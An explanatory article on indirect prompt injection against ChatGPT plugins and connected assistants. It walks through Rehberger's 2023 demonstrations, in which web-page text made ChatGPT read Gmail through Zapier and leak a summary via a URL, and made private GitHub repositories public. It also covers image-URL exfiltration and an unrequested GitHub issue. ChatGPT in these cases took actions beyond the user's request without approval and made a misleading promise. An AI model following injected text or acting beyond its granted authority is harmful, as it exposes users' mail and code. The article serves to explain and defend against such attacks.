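# Prompt injection attacks that make AI assistants leak private email and source code

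## What lets a stranger's text operate someone's mailbox or code account

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a system that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker places instructions in material the model will process, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, coined the term in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

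When chatbots could only produce text, a successful injection mostly led to silly or embarrassing replies. In 2023, companies began connecting chatbots to email accounts, file stores and GitHub, where many programmers keep their source code in public or private repositories. A connected assistant can search a mailbox or change a repository for its user, and a stranger whose text reaches the assistant can sometimes make it do these things too. In remarks quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT could quickly become the weak link in cybersecurity*, Willison called this the point where prompt injection turns from a curiosity into "a genuinely dangerous vulnerability".

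### One request, step by step

An assistant can summarise a user's latest email because the user has already connected the account. During that setup, the assistant's software sends the user to the email provider's own sign-in page, where the user reviews and approves a list of permissions. The provider then issues an OAuth token, a credential that lets one service act on a user's account at another without the user sharing a password. The token covers whatever the user approved, such as only reading email or both reading and sending it, and it keeps working for later requests.

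The request to summarise then runs as follows.

1. Software assembles the context window, the single stretch of text that the model reads. It holds general instructions from the assistant's maker, descriptions of the available tools, and the user's message. When OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023 (a plugin was an outside service that ChatGPT could call), it explained that the documentation for each enabled plugin went into the conversation in just this way.
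2. The model writes a tool call, a structured request such as "list the latest emails, limit one". This is still only text. As OpenAI put it, emitting text is all that a language model can do unaided, and another process has to act on what it writes.
3. Ordinary software picks up the tool call, attaches the OAuth token and sends the request to the email provider. The provider checks the token, finds it valid and returns the email.
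4. The software pastes the email into the context window below the user's question, and the model carries on from there. It may write the summary. It may also write another tool call, in which case the cycle repeats.

The stranger's text enters at the fourth step. Anyone who knows an address can send mail to it, so the newest text in the context window may come from someone the user has never met. The next tool call depends on everything in the window, including that email.

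Users have some control over the later steps, but less than the settings might suggest. OpenAI's current help page for connected apps lists permission options that range from always asking to, for some apps, allowing every action. These options change when ChatGPT asks for approval, but not what it can access. Users can remove that access only by disconnecting the app. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* for 25 August 2026 introduced tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives or when someone proposes or updates a code change on GitHub. With such a task in place, a stranger's message can start the assistant while the user is away, although actions that need approval still wait for the user.

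The names for these connections have changed. OpenAI closed its 2023 plugins in April 2024 and later offered connectors. According to the automation company Zapier, OpenAI renamed the connectors "apps" in late 2025, then folded them into a new product that it again calls plugins. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) launched an open standard, MCP, under which a program called an MCP server offers tools to an assistant. OpenAI's developers now build ChatGPT apps on MCP too.

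### Instructions and data in one stretch of text

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named the attack through the fourth step "indirect prompt injection". The attacker plants instructions in content that the victim's assistant is likely to retrieve, such as a web page, a document or a piece of shared code, or emails them to the victim, without ever typing anything into the assistant. Unlike in jailbreaking, where people try to talk a chatbot out of its maker's rules, the user is the victim and has usually done nothing unusual.

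Greshake and colleagues demonstrated their attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications they built on GPT-4. They compared processing retrieved text to running code from an unknown source. They also foresaw attacks on personal assistants that can read and send email and have access to personal data, and they pointed out that injected text could spread through such assistants from one mailbox to the next. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack as instructions inside outside content influencing an agent beyond the authority that anyone granted to that content.

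David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, that software can't simply mark an email as data and have the model obey only the user. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, where a database runs a user's text as a command, by sending the database a command with a blank in it and supplying the text separately. The database then never runs that text as a command, whatever it contains. This works because a database engine processes commands and data differently, whereas a language model processes all its input the same way, by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). He concludes that a complete fix like the one for SQL injection may never arrive.

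Makers of assistants use special markers to label which passages in the context window come from the maker, the user or a tool, and they train the model to give each source different weight. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how these labels affect the model's internal activity. They put identical passages of web text under five different labels and trained simple classifiers to recover the label from that activity. Because the words were the same each time, the classifiers could learn only the label's effect. When applied to injected text, the classifiers identified the source that the text imitated instead of the one on its label, so a command in a web page was classified as the user's because it sounded like a user.

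This misreading also predicted whether an attack would succeed. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, the attacker succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. That correlation could have another cause, but when Ye and colleagues reworded one set of injections to remove the imitation while keeping the content, success fell from 61% to 10%. Labels and training still give some protection. In another of their tests, most models obeyed a plainly worded injection in 2% of attempts or fewer. The researchers attribute this to models recognising familiar attacks, which would give much less protection against an unfamiliar one.

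### The confused deputy

Security engineers named this sort of fault the "confused deputy" long before chatbots. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operating system let Tymshare's compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, write files in the directory where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked the compiler's rights, so the billing information was lost.

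Every component had worked as its programmers intended. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler "serves two masters", with some authority from each, and had no way to specify which authority to use for which file.

An assistant connected to a mailbox is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. Its authority comes from the user, through the OAuth token, but the text that steers it comes from both the user and anyone who can get a message in front of it. When the model writes a tool call, the software attaches the same token whichever passage prompted the call, so the email provider receives a valid request from a service the user approved. Hardy's solution was to tie each permission to the request it was meant for, so that the compiler would have written the debugging output using only a permission the user had supplied. That works when a program handles each party's work in fixed places.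 The assistant is worse off in one respect, because a language model has no such places, which is why David C calls it "inherently confusable".

He therefore advises anyone designing such a system to assume that, at worst, an injection would let the attacker use its tools directly. That would do almost no harm if the assistant can only look up the weather, but if it can read and send all of a person's mail, the result would be close to losing the account.

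### Why permission to read is enough

The best-known confused deputy on the web is the browser, which attackers exploit through cross-site request forgery. MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)* gives the example of a customer who signs in to a bank's site, which stores a cookie in the browser as proof of identity. Later the customer visits a page that an attacker controls, and code on that page makes the browser send the bank a request to transfer money. If the browser includes the customer's cookie with the request, the bank makes the transfer.

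Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a May 2023 post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, applied the comparison to ChatGPT. Rehberger had noticed that text on a web page could make ChatGPT start a flight search through the travel company Expedia's plugin when the user had only asked it to open the page. He called this cross-plugin request forgery, in which text that arrives through one plugin makes the assistant call another.

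The web's defences against forged requests don't protect a hijacked assistant. They work because a forged request starts on the wrong site. A bank can put an unpredictable value into its own transfer form and refuse any request that lacks it, or it can check a header in which modern browsers report where a request began. An assistant's genuine and forged tool calls come from the same program with the same token, and in an ordinary set-up nothing in the request records which sentence in the context window led to it.

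The attacks also differ in where the reply goes. *Cross-Site Request Forgery (CSRF)*, from the web security foundation OWASP, notes that the attack is aimed at changing things rather than stealing data. If a forged request makes the bank return an account statement, the statement goes to the victim's browser, where the attacker normally cannot see it. In an assistant, the reply goes into the context window. The model can then copy it into the next tool call, which may go to the attacker.

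Read-only access is of little use to someone forging requests on the web, but it can be enough to steal data through an assistant. In 2023, OpenAI restricted its own browsing plugin to GET requests, the kind a browser sends to fetch a page, and ruled out submitting forms. OpenAI acknowledged that this reduced some risks without removing them. A GET request still contains an address, which can contain data. If the assistant fetches a page whose address ends in the summary of a private email, whoever runs that site receives the summary. Rehberger used this method to get an email out of ChatGPT in his demonstration.

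### Three conditions for theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could control, and a way to communicate with the outside, which security researchers call an exfiltration channel. A user can check for this combination without knowing how prompt injection works.

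An attacker can steal data through an assistant only if the assistant has access to private data, reads text from strangers, and can send data out. Without private data, there is nothing to steal. If the assistant only processes text its user wrote, it never receives the attacker's instructions. If it can't send anything out, the data stays where it is. Even when all three conditions are met, the attack may fail because the model may ignore the injected text on any given try, but Willison argues that nobody can count on that. He criticizes filtering products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording the text until something gets through.

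In practice, private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out are hard to keep apart. A mailbox contains the first two, and an assistant with permission to send mail has the third. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* pointed out in May 2025 that GitHub's official MCP server also combined all three. By June of that year, he could list more than a dozen AI products in which researchers had shown leaks of this kind. The vendors had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the exfiltration channel. Vendors can change that part most easily, because users want the assistant to read both their own data and what other people send them. Closing it does not protect a user who then adds another vendor's tool with its own channel.

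Willison's rule covers theft, but some of the attacks from 2023 onwards did other kinds of damage. An attacker can alter or delete files in a repository if the assistant reads untrusted content and has permission to write. The same two conditions are enough to switch a repository from private to public, which another of the 2023 demonstrations made ChatGPT do. That change opens the code to everyone, including the attacker, without the assistant having to read or send any of it. Blocking suspicious web addresses would not have prevented this.

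### What OpenAI reported at launch

OpenAI knew about the danger before it opened plugins to users. According to its March 2023 announcement, red teams inside and outside the company had attacked the product to find its faults. They found ways for plugins, "if released without safeguards", to carry out sophisticated prompt injection, send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse information sent to the plugin. OpenAI said it was using the results to restrict risky behaviour, show users more clearly what plugins were doing, and justify a gradual release.

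OpenAI described safeguards in any detail only for the two plugins it ran itself, the web browser and a tool for running code. One of the first third-party plugins, from Zapier, let ChatGPT read a user's email. Two months later, Rehberger complained that plugin developers had "little (no?)" guidance on which threats ChatGPT dealt with and which it left to them.

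## The 2023 demonstration that made ChatGPT read and send out email

On 19 May 2023, Rehberger posted a screenshot in which ChatGPT opened a web page, looked up the latest email in the user's mailbox, and sent a summary of it to an outside server. The user had only asked it to open the page. Willison (2023), in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called it the first working proof of concept he had seen of an injection stealing private data through ChatGPT's plugins. Rehberger had built up to it over about six weeks. By then he knew how data could leave a chat, how a stranger's text could get into one, and that such text could start a second plugin.

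### Pictures, jokes and a flight search

The first part of the attack to be discovered was a way to send data out of ChatGPT. In 2023, ChatGPT displayed a picture whenever the model wrote the picture's web address in a certain format. The user's browser fetched the picture without a click, so an attacker whose text steered the answer could make the model send out a summary of the conversation as part of the address. Roman Samoilenko noticed this in late March, and Rehberger found it independently a few days later. Rehberger's blog post *ChatGPT Plugins* showed a web page using this method to send out text from earlier in the chat, including a password-like phrase.

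Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI on 9 April. He writes that after some discussion, OpenAI told him that displaying such images was a feature and that it planned no changes. Without plugins, an attacker had to get text into the chat some other way, such as by hiding it in a passage that the victim copied from a website and pasted in. Rehberger had warned OpenAI that plugins would remove this obstacle because they could fetch the attacker's text themselves.

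When Tom's Hardware tried a version of the image attack on ChatGPT for *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More*, the model refused on that occasion, explaining that inserting the image was unsafe. But Rehberger's server was still receiving a consenting victim's conversation in December 2023, the day before he noticed a fix, according to Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. OpenAI had made the ChatGPT website check an image's address before displaying it. The check still let small amounts of data through, and the iPhone app did not have it. Rehberger wrote in *Trust No AI* (2024) that the Mac app OpenAI released that year also lacked the check.

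Rehberger's next demonstration fed outside text to ChatGPT through VoxScript, a plugin that let it read the transcripts of YouTube videos. He added instructions to the end of the transcript of one of his own videos. Embrace the Red's *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts* shows that ChatGPT summarised the video, then took on the name Genie and told jokes. Willison (2023) linked to the demonstration on 15 May, in a note with the same title, as the first injection against a ChatGPT plugin he had seen in the wild.

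Other people could test this attack because the video was public. In *Testing a Red Team's Claim of a Successful "Injection Attack" of ChatGPT-4*, Losey (2023), a lawyer who writes about technology, expected to find the claim bogus and asked for the summary several times on 18 and 19 May. Genie appeared and told the same joke every time, but ChatGPT never printed another line that the instructions in the transcript called for. Soon afterwards the attack seemed to stop working. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts* reports a success rate of about 20%. When the injection worked, ChatGPT added the joke but usually not the new name, and most other instructions the reporter tried had no effect.

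The same reporter could not get an injection to work through another video plugin or two plugins that read PDFs. But a week later, Tom's Hardware gave one of those PDF plugins a CV with hidden praise, and ChatGPT repeated the praise and recommended the candidate. The earlier failure with that plugin was therefore due at least partly to the injection's wording.

Unlike the joke, the Expedia search had an effect outside the chat. Tom's Hardware reproduced it by adding a request for flights from Seattle to Hawaii to a copy of one of its own articles. ChatGPT summarised the article correctly through WebPilot, a plugin that opens web pages. It then wrote "You mentioned that you want to find" a flight, although the user had not mentioned one, started the Expedia plugin without asking, and listed three flights with booking links. ChatGPT had attributed a sentence on a web page to the user, a confusion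 that Ye and colleagues later measured inside models.

### From a web page to the mailbox

An unwanted flight search does little harm, so Rehberger looked for a plugin that could act as the user. He chose Zapier's, which could reach Gmail, Google Drive, Slack and thousands of other services. Asplund's interview *Mike Knoop, co-founder of Zapier, on Zapier's LLM-powered future* describes how a user connected it, first giving ChatGPT access to their Zapier data in a pop-up window and then picking the actions it could take, such as finding an email.

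With WebPilot and Zapier both switched on, the attack ran as follows.

| Step | Whose authority it uses | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks ChatGPT to open a page, and WebPilot fetches it | The user's, for something the user wants | The result of an ordinary request |
| The page's text enters the context window and the model follows it | Nobody's: the page's author has no rights over the user's accounts | ChatGPT announcing what it will do next |
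| ChatGPT calls Zapier, which fetches the latest email from Gmail | The user's, through permissions granted during set-up | No request for approval |
| The model summarises the email in 20 words and adds the summary to a web address | None needed, since this is only writing | Little or nothing, because the injected text asks for silence |
| ChatGPT has WebPilot load that address, and the attacker's server records it | Only the ability to open a web page, which the user gave WebPilot | Another page request, again with no approval |

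The user had given ChatGPT permission to call Zapier and had given Zapier a key to Gmail. Knoop explains that a caller only had to send Zapier an instruction in plain language. A language model at Zapier turned the instruction into a Gmail request, which Zapier signed with the user's key. Zapier then cut Gmail's response to at most 350 tokens to fit into another model's prompt. Neither Zapier nor Gmail could detect that the instruction had come from a web page, so both were confused deputies along with ChatGPT.

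The attack was visible. Rehberger had written the web page so that ChatGPT would announce that the injection had succeeded, which a thief would leave out. In the output that Willison quoted, ChatGPT also set out its whole plan, which Rehberger hadn't asked for. It began with the words "let's proceed to the next steps as per the instructions", without mentioning that the instructions came from the web page.

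People soon disputed whether this gave the user a fair chance to intervene. Rehberger's original post, which Thacker (2023) reproduces, asked OpenAI "Why no human in the loop?", meaning a person who has to approve an action before it happens. A contributor to *Plugin injection attack, pseudo code prompts, chain of thought, plugin orchestration*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, found the question disingenuous. The contributor wrote that Rehberger was the human in the loop, since he had enabled the plugins and could have pressed the stop button at any time. Another replied that people start a request and then switch to a different tab. The reply is more convincing, because a stop button protects only someone who is watching, understands what is happening and reacts within seconds, while an approval step holds the action back until the user returns.

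Even twenty words of one email can matter. Thacker pointed out that many online services reset forgotten passwords by email, so an attacker who can read the right message can take over other accounts. The attacker also did not need to own the page that the victim opened. Rehberger noted that anyone who controls some of the text on a page can inject instructions, and Thacker imagined advertisers placing them on millions of pages for AI assistants to read.

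### How strong the evidence is

The evidence for the email attack comes from one researcher, Rehberger, who published screenshots of one email being leaked from one mailbox. He did not say how many attempts it took, and there is no known victim. He withheld the text of the injection until the post that announced Zapier's fix, and by then nobody could use it to rerun the original attack.

Even so, one success is enough to show that the attack was possible, and that no safeguard at OpenAI, WebPilot or Zapier reliably stopped a stranger's web page from making ChatGPT read the user's email and send it out. Independent evidence also supports parts of the story. Tom's Hardware got one plugin to start another in the same way, and Zapier thought the report serious enough to change its product.

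The demonstration doesn't show how often the attack would have worked. The closest figures come from the VoxScript tests, where attacks worked anywhere from one time in five to every time, but those attacks only had to produce a joke. Stealing the email required ChatGPT to carry out several instructions in the right order. Tom's Hardware argued that even a 10% success rate would be good enough for a thief working at scale. That seems right where planting the text costs almost nothing, but it assumes that many people browse with a mailbox connected, and nobody had counted how many did in May 2023. GPT-4's success rate that month would also be a poor guide to current models, although researchers have since extracted email through ChatGPT's later Gmail connector.

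### Why Zapier moved the approval out of the chat

On his blog, Embrace The Red, Rehberger credits Zapier with acting promptly. The company added what he calls an authenticated confirmation, which required the user to approve an action while logged in to Zapier before it went through. According to *Use AI actions within an AI app*, a Zapier help page for the same family of tools, the user follows a link to a preview, checks each field, corrects any errors and clicks a button to run the action. The AI app cannot use the results until then.

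ChatGPT could open links, so if opening an approval link in the chat counted as consent, injected text could tell ChatGPT to open the link, thereby approving its own request. Zapier's version requires the user's logged-in session on Zapier's website, which ChatGPT does not have, so only the user can approve the action.

Protection also depends on which actions need approval. *Trust No AI* describes the fix as asking the user to confirm "before sending an email". That rule would not have stopped the original attack, because ChatGPT read a message through Zapier and sent the summary out through WebPilot, not by email. The procedure on Zapier's help page would have stopped it, because it withholds the results of any action, including a mailbox search.

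### Developers who found the confirmation a nuisance

Other plugin developers were not eager to copy Zapier. In *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, Saif asked for advice on behalf of the Email by Nylas plugin after a security team passed on an article about the attack. Saif knew that Zapier sent users to its website to approve each request, but felt that this made the product "just worse" to use and wanted a middle ground. Nobody on the forum had one, and one reply said that if an easy, known solution existed, developers would already be using it.

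The complaint is partly fair, because people connect an assistant to their mailbox to save effort, and visiting another website for every search uses up much of the effort saved. For security, though, someone has to tell genuine requests from forged ones, and only the user knows what they asked for. Someone who wanted a summary of a web page has good reason to be suspicious when Zapier asks permission to search their email.

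Developers can limit the interruptions to plugins that could do real damage. A few weeks later, Rehberger counted 445 approved plugins for Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*. Only 51 used OAuth, which he took as a sign that a plugin probably acted for the user and might reach personal data. The other 394 could have kept working with few or no added interruptions, but Saif's plugin would still have needed them because it handled email.

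Rehberger wanted OpenAI to solve the problem inside ChatGPT so that each developer would not have to. His proposals were:

- By default, one plugin should not be able to start another, above all when the second can do something serious.
- Users should see which plugin ChatGPT is about to call and what data it will send, and perhaps be able to edit the data first.
- OpenAI should publish a threat model and a "security contract" stating which dangers ChatGPT deals with and which it leaves to plugin developers.
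- ChatGPT should treat whatever comes back from a plugin as untrustworthy, and plugins should not blindly trust calls from ChatGPT.
- Everyone should class plugins that handle personal data or act as the user as high-risk.
- A model that reads untrusted text should work in isolation from the one that controls the tools, an idea he took from Willison.

His earlier post on image leaks had also questioned why plugins had access to the entire conversation, and suggested a separate feature for displaying pictures. He advised users to point plugins only at data they fully trust. Thacker's advice, not to combine web browsing with any tool that can reach sensitive data, was easier to follow.

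In a later Embrace the Red post, *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT*, Rehberger proposed a rule that comes closer to what Saif was looking for. An assistant should stop calling sensitive tools automatically once untrusted data has entered the context window. A user could then ask for the latest email in a new chat without having to approve the search, but would have to approve it if the assistant had just read a web page. With an email plugin, every sensitive call after the first fetched message may need approval, because that message may come from a stranger.

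OpenAI adopted part of this. Within weeks it had added a rule that it would reject plugins from its store if they took actions without asking the user to confirm. It later replaced plugins with custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, whose creators can mark an action as consequential so that ChatGPT has to ask first. ChatGPT now also asks for approval before it visits certain links, which adds a check at the step where data leaves in Rehberger's attack.

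Zapier's own tools became more permissive. Wojciech (2025), *Zapier AI Actions in ChatGPT*, is a question on Zapier's community forum from a user who wanted an assistant he could use in the car, where he can't type. He complains that confirming every action makes the product "little unproductive". The reply quotes Zapier's instructions for switching off the preview, which some AI apps allow, and adds that the preview is off by default inside GPTs. Wojciech had already switched it off, but ChatGPT was still asking for confirmation.

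## The 2023 demonstration that made private GitHub repositories public

A few weeks after the email demonstration, in which ChatGPT sent stolen text out through the WebPilot plugin, Rehberger found an attack that exposed private code on GitHub itself instead of sending it elsewhere. He posted a screenshot on Embrace the Red in which a web page made ChatGPT call a plugin named Chat with Code and make all of the logged-in user's private repositories public.

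### A plugin that could run any GitHub function

Chat with Code was a plugin that let people talk to ChatGPT about their code on GitHub. Its developer's description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *github-chatgpt-plugin*, calls it a "meta plugin". An ordinary plugin gave ChatGPT a short list of operations, such as searching for flights or hotels. Chat with Code gave it one general operation, which ran whichever function ChatGPT chose from Octokit, GitHub's library for programs that use its service. If a user asked what a repository was for, ChatGPT chose the function that fetches repository information and filled in the owner and repository names. The plugin ran the function and returned GitHub's raw response. Logging in to GitHub was optional, but ChatGPT could not reach a user's private repositories without it.

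This design saved the developer from writing a separate feature for every task. It also gave Chat with Code the GitHub library's ability to change who can see a repository, without anyone having to decide whether a chatbot should be able to do that.

The attack worked only if the user had logged in to GitHub through Chat with Code and switched on a plugin that reads web pages.

As in the email attack, the instructions were on a page that the user asked ChatGPT to open. This time they made ChatGPT call Chat with Code, which passed the request to GitHub with the user's authority, and GitHub made the repositories public. ChatGPT then thanked the user and listed the repositories it had changed.

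Rehberger took down the page with the harmful instructions but left a milder one online, so anyone with WebPilot and Chat with Code could test the claim at their own risk. This was not possible with the email attack. The milder page made ChatGPT create a repository called GOT-PWNED and open an issue (an entry in a project's list of bug reports and requests) in each of the user's private repositories to ask why this was possible. The code stayed private, and the user only had to clear up the new repository and issues. Rehberger did not report how often either version worked, or whether anyone else's test succeeded.

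He was also exploring whether the instructions could arrive through Chat with Code itself, without a web page. Researchers later leaked private code in a similar way, by planting text in public GitHub issues.

### Why switching back does not undo the damage

Unlike the email attack, which only read data and sent it to the attacker's server, the Chat with Code attack changed a repository's visibility. The attacker needed no server because the code became public on GitHub itself. According to GitHub's *Setting repository visibility*, anyone can see a public repository's code and fork it, which means making their own copy on GitHub. The logs of the project's automated jobs also become visible. The change exposes everything in the repository, whereas the email attack leaked a 20-word summary of one message.

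The attacker gives up some control. They aren't notified whose repositories have become public, so they have to look for the change in the activity GitHub publishes, and other people can find the code the same way. The attack therefore suits someone who wants to cause damage at least as well as someone who wants the code for themselves.

Making the repository private again does not recall the copies. GitHub's *Forks* explains that public forks stay public in a separate network when the original becomes private, and GitHub cannot control copies that people have downloaded. A leaked email is just as hard to get back, but the visibility setting is more deceptive because it looks easy to reverse. An owner who noticed within the hour would still have to replace every password and key in the code and logs, and could not undo the exposure of the code itself.

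GitHub's website makes people slow down before they make a private repository public. They have to open the repository's settings, find an area labelled "Danger Zone", and choose the new visibility. Then they confirm that they have the right repository, click to say that they have read and understood the effects, and click once more to make it public. The Chat with Code plugin let ChatGPT make the same change by calling GitHub's functions directly, without going through any of these warning screens.

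Read and write permissions need separate protection. Removing ChatGPT's permission to change repositories would have stopped the publication, but Rehberger wrote that a malicious page could also use Chat with Code to steal private code. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* notes that ChatGPT had several ways of sending data from a plugin to an attacker's server.

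### The survey of the plugin store

Rehberger came across Chat with Code while checking plugins that used OAuth, 51 of the 445 in the store, because an OAuth token lets a plugin act on its user's account. OpenAI required plugins that take actions in the world to use OAuth, according to a reply in *This plugin's service doesn't align with ChatGPT's accepted use cases*, a thread on OpenAI's forum about a rejected video plugin. The reply also lists a requirement that users confirm actions, with Zapier as the example to follow.

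Over several weeks, Rehberger tried a few of the 51 plugins. Besides Chat with Code, he found others that an injection could use to read personal information, steal secrets or run code on remote machines. He did not say how many he tried or how many of those were vulnerable, so it is unknown how many of the 51 plugins that deserved a check were vulnerable.

Chat with Code changed people's repositories without asking, so the confirmation rule should have kept it out of the store. Rehberger concluded that OpenAI was not enforcing the rule. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023), an academic study of the same store, came to the same view of OpenAI's enforcement, based partly on Rehberger's post and partly on what plugin developers said. OpenAI had assigned a single reviewer to all the published plugins, which the study offers as a likely reason for the lack of enforcement.

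OpenAI knew about this type of attack by then. In June 2023 it announced function calling, which lets outside developers have the model write tool calls for their own software. *OpenAI introduces function calling for GPT-4* quotes a passage that mentions a proof-of-concept exploit in which untrusted data from a tool makes the model perform unintended actions. OpenAI advised developers to use trusted sources and to ask the user before any action with real-world effects. Rehberger suspected that the exploit was his. He had contacted OpenAI at least four times over several months, with little or no response. He had also been writing to plugin developers one by one, and some never answered.

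### The accident that got the plugin removed

OpenAI removed Chat with Code from the store because of a mistake that involved no attacker. A Reddit user posted a conversation in which ChatGPT had opened a GitHub issue that the user had not asked for. Commenters pointed out that the user had switched on Chat with Code and another plugin, Link Reader. The story reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and a few hours later OpenAI removed Chat with Code for failing to ask for confirmation.

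A commenter on Hacker News looked through the plugin's source code and found no instructions telling ChatGPT when to open an issue, though they had expected some. But the plugin's description, which ChatGPT reads and users generally don't, gave "create issue" as an example of a command. Another commenter thought this was enough to make opening an issue look like a natural next step, and said the user clearly had not known that the plugin could do it. That explanation seems the most likely, although nobody could replay the conversation to test it.

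ChatGPT had also promised to ask the user's permission in future, which the same commenter called "wildly misleading". The promise applied at most to the rest of that chat, and ChatGPT might not have kept it even there. Only software outside the model could have enforced the promise, by blocking the action until the user approved it.

Such a check would have prevented both the accident and the publication of private code, because in both cases the plugin immediately carried out a request to change something on GitHub. ChatGPT had misjudged what its user wanted in the accident and followed a stranger's instructions in Rehberger's demonstration.

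Rehberger's demonstration had not led OpenAI to remove the plugin, although it showed much worse damage than one stray issue. A commenter on Hacker News linked to it as an example of what else the plugin could do. In a notice, the developer said that OpenAI had removed the plugin for being "too autonomous" and promised an update that would require confirmation before ChatGPT posted or deleted anything. Taken literally, that would still let ChatGPT make a repository public or read private code without asking, because neither action is posting or deleting.

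For the custom GPTs that replaced plugins, OpenAI built confirmation into ChatGPT itself. According to its *Production notes on GPT Actions*, ChatGPT must by default ask the user to confirm every operation except GET requests. Developers can override this, and ChatGPT then shows a button to always allow the operation. The default works only if reading and writing are separate operations. In Chat with Code, every function used the same operation, so a single setting would have covered both fetching a project's description and publishing its code.

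OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, the rules for its current plugin directory, forbid that design. Developers who connect tools through an MCP server must submit each operation as a separate tool, and may not use a general-purpose tool to run operations that OpenAI has not reviewed. They must also label any tool whose effects may be destructive or irreversible. A tool may still need the label if its action can be undone, so the rule fits a tool that changes a repository's visibility. OpenAI also says the labels do not replace human confirmation for irreversible operations.

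### What researchers found across the store

Rehberger was looking for plugins that a stranger's text could misuse, while Iqbal and colleagues mostly studied what a plugin's own developer could do to users, to ChatGPT or to other plugins. They started with known attacks on websites, phones and smart-home devices, and worked out which ones would also apply to a chatbot with plugins. Then they downloaded the files that described 268 plugins to ChatGPT, from the store as it stood on 6 June 2023, and checked them for signs of each attack. When a plugin looked risky, they installed it and tested the suspect feature. They revised their list of attacks as they went, and finished at the end of July.

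The table gives some of the researchers' counts. Each plugin could do harm, but they do not claim that its developer intended any.

| What a plugin could do | Plugins | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data about users | 35 | PDF Exporter, which turned chats into PDFs, received login details that a user had typed earlier |
| Take over a user's account on another service | 27 | Two plugins called Upskillr had the same code but different hosts, so a user could install the wrong one |
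| Capture requests on a whole topic | 14 | Expedia's description told ChatGPT always to use its plugin for travel |
| Take requests meant for another plugin | 12 | ChatGPT sent shoppers who had asked for the Tira plugin to one called Jio |
| Control ChatGPT's behaviour for a whole session | 6 | AMZPRO made ChatGPT answer in English when a user wrote in Urdu and had not called the plugin |
| Take over a user's machine | 2 | ChatSSHPlug asked users for the password or private key to their server |

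Several of these problems came from the descriptions that plugin developers wrote for ChatGPT, and the accidental GitHub issue probably did too. Expedia's description may help explain why a sentence about flights on a web page was enough to start its plugin in the earlier tests.

A search for plugins that use OAuth can miss risky ones like ChatSSHPlug, which asks for a password in the chat. Such a plugin can do as much damage as one with an OAuth token. Sharing a password is also riskier for users, because it may open everything on the server, while a token can be limited to certain permissions. Iqbal and colleagues therefore recommended OAuth as the safer way to give a plugin access.

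Their main proposal was to run each plugin in its own sandbox, a closed-off environment, instead of in a shared conversation. Information would pass between sandboxes only by fixed rules, as it does between websites in a browser. They also wanted phone-style permissions, and they wanted OpenAI to host the plugins' code so that developers could not change it after review. A sandbox could have kept instructions in a web page from reaching Chat with Code, but not instructions in a GitHub issue, which Chat with Code would have read itself.

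Iqbal and colleagues sent OpenAI their findings before publishing. OpenAI thanked them but decided that the issues posed no security risk to its platform. The researchers replied that the issues put users and plugins at risk as well as the platform. At least one plugin developer told them that it had already reported its problem to OpenAI, because only OpenAI could fix it, and that OpenAI had not done so.

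Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a security flaw. Iqbal and colleagues did not carry out an attack, and many of the plugins they listed were doing what their users wanted. For example, a plugin that turns chats into PDFs has to receive the chats. But the Chat with Code attack showed that a plugin does not have to be dishonest to be exploited.

### AskTheCode, where the attacker had the token

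A flaw in AskTheCode, another plugin for asking ChatGPT about code on GitHub, also exposed private repositories, but it did not involve prompt injection. Carmel (2024) reported it for Salt Labs, Salt Security's research team, in *Security Flaws within ChatGPT Ecosystem Allowed Access to Accounts On Third-Party Websites*.

SC Media's *ChatGPT 0-click plugin exploit risked leak of private GitHub repos* explains how the exploit worked. AskTheCode used PluginLab, a framework many developers used to build plugins. When the plugin needed a token, it sent PluginLab the user's member number. PluginLab did not check who sent the request, so an attacker could get a victim's token by sending the victim's member number, which could be worked out from their email address. After passing the token to ChatGPT, the attacker could use AskTheCode to list the victim's private repositories and read their files.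 Carmel's team found the same flaw in several other plugins built with PluginLab.

The victim did not have to click a link, open a web page or be using ChatGPT at the time. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT plugin vulnerabilities exposed data, accounts* describes the result as control of the victim's GitHub account. Salt Security (2024) describes it more narrowly, as a takeover of the victim's account with the plugin, which gave access to GitHub. By Salt's description, the attacker could do whatever AskTheCode could do. The demonstration only involved reading code. Salt reported its findings to OpenAI in July 2023 and to the plugin developers in September, and they fixed the flaws. Salt said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

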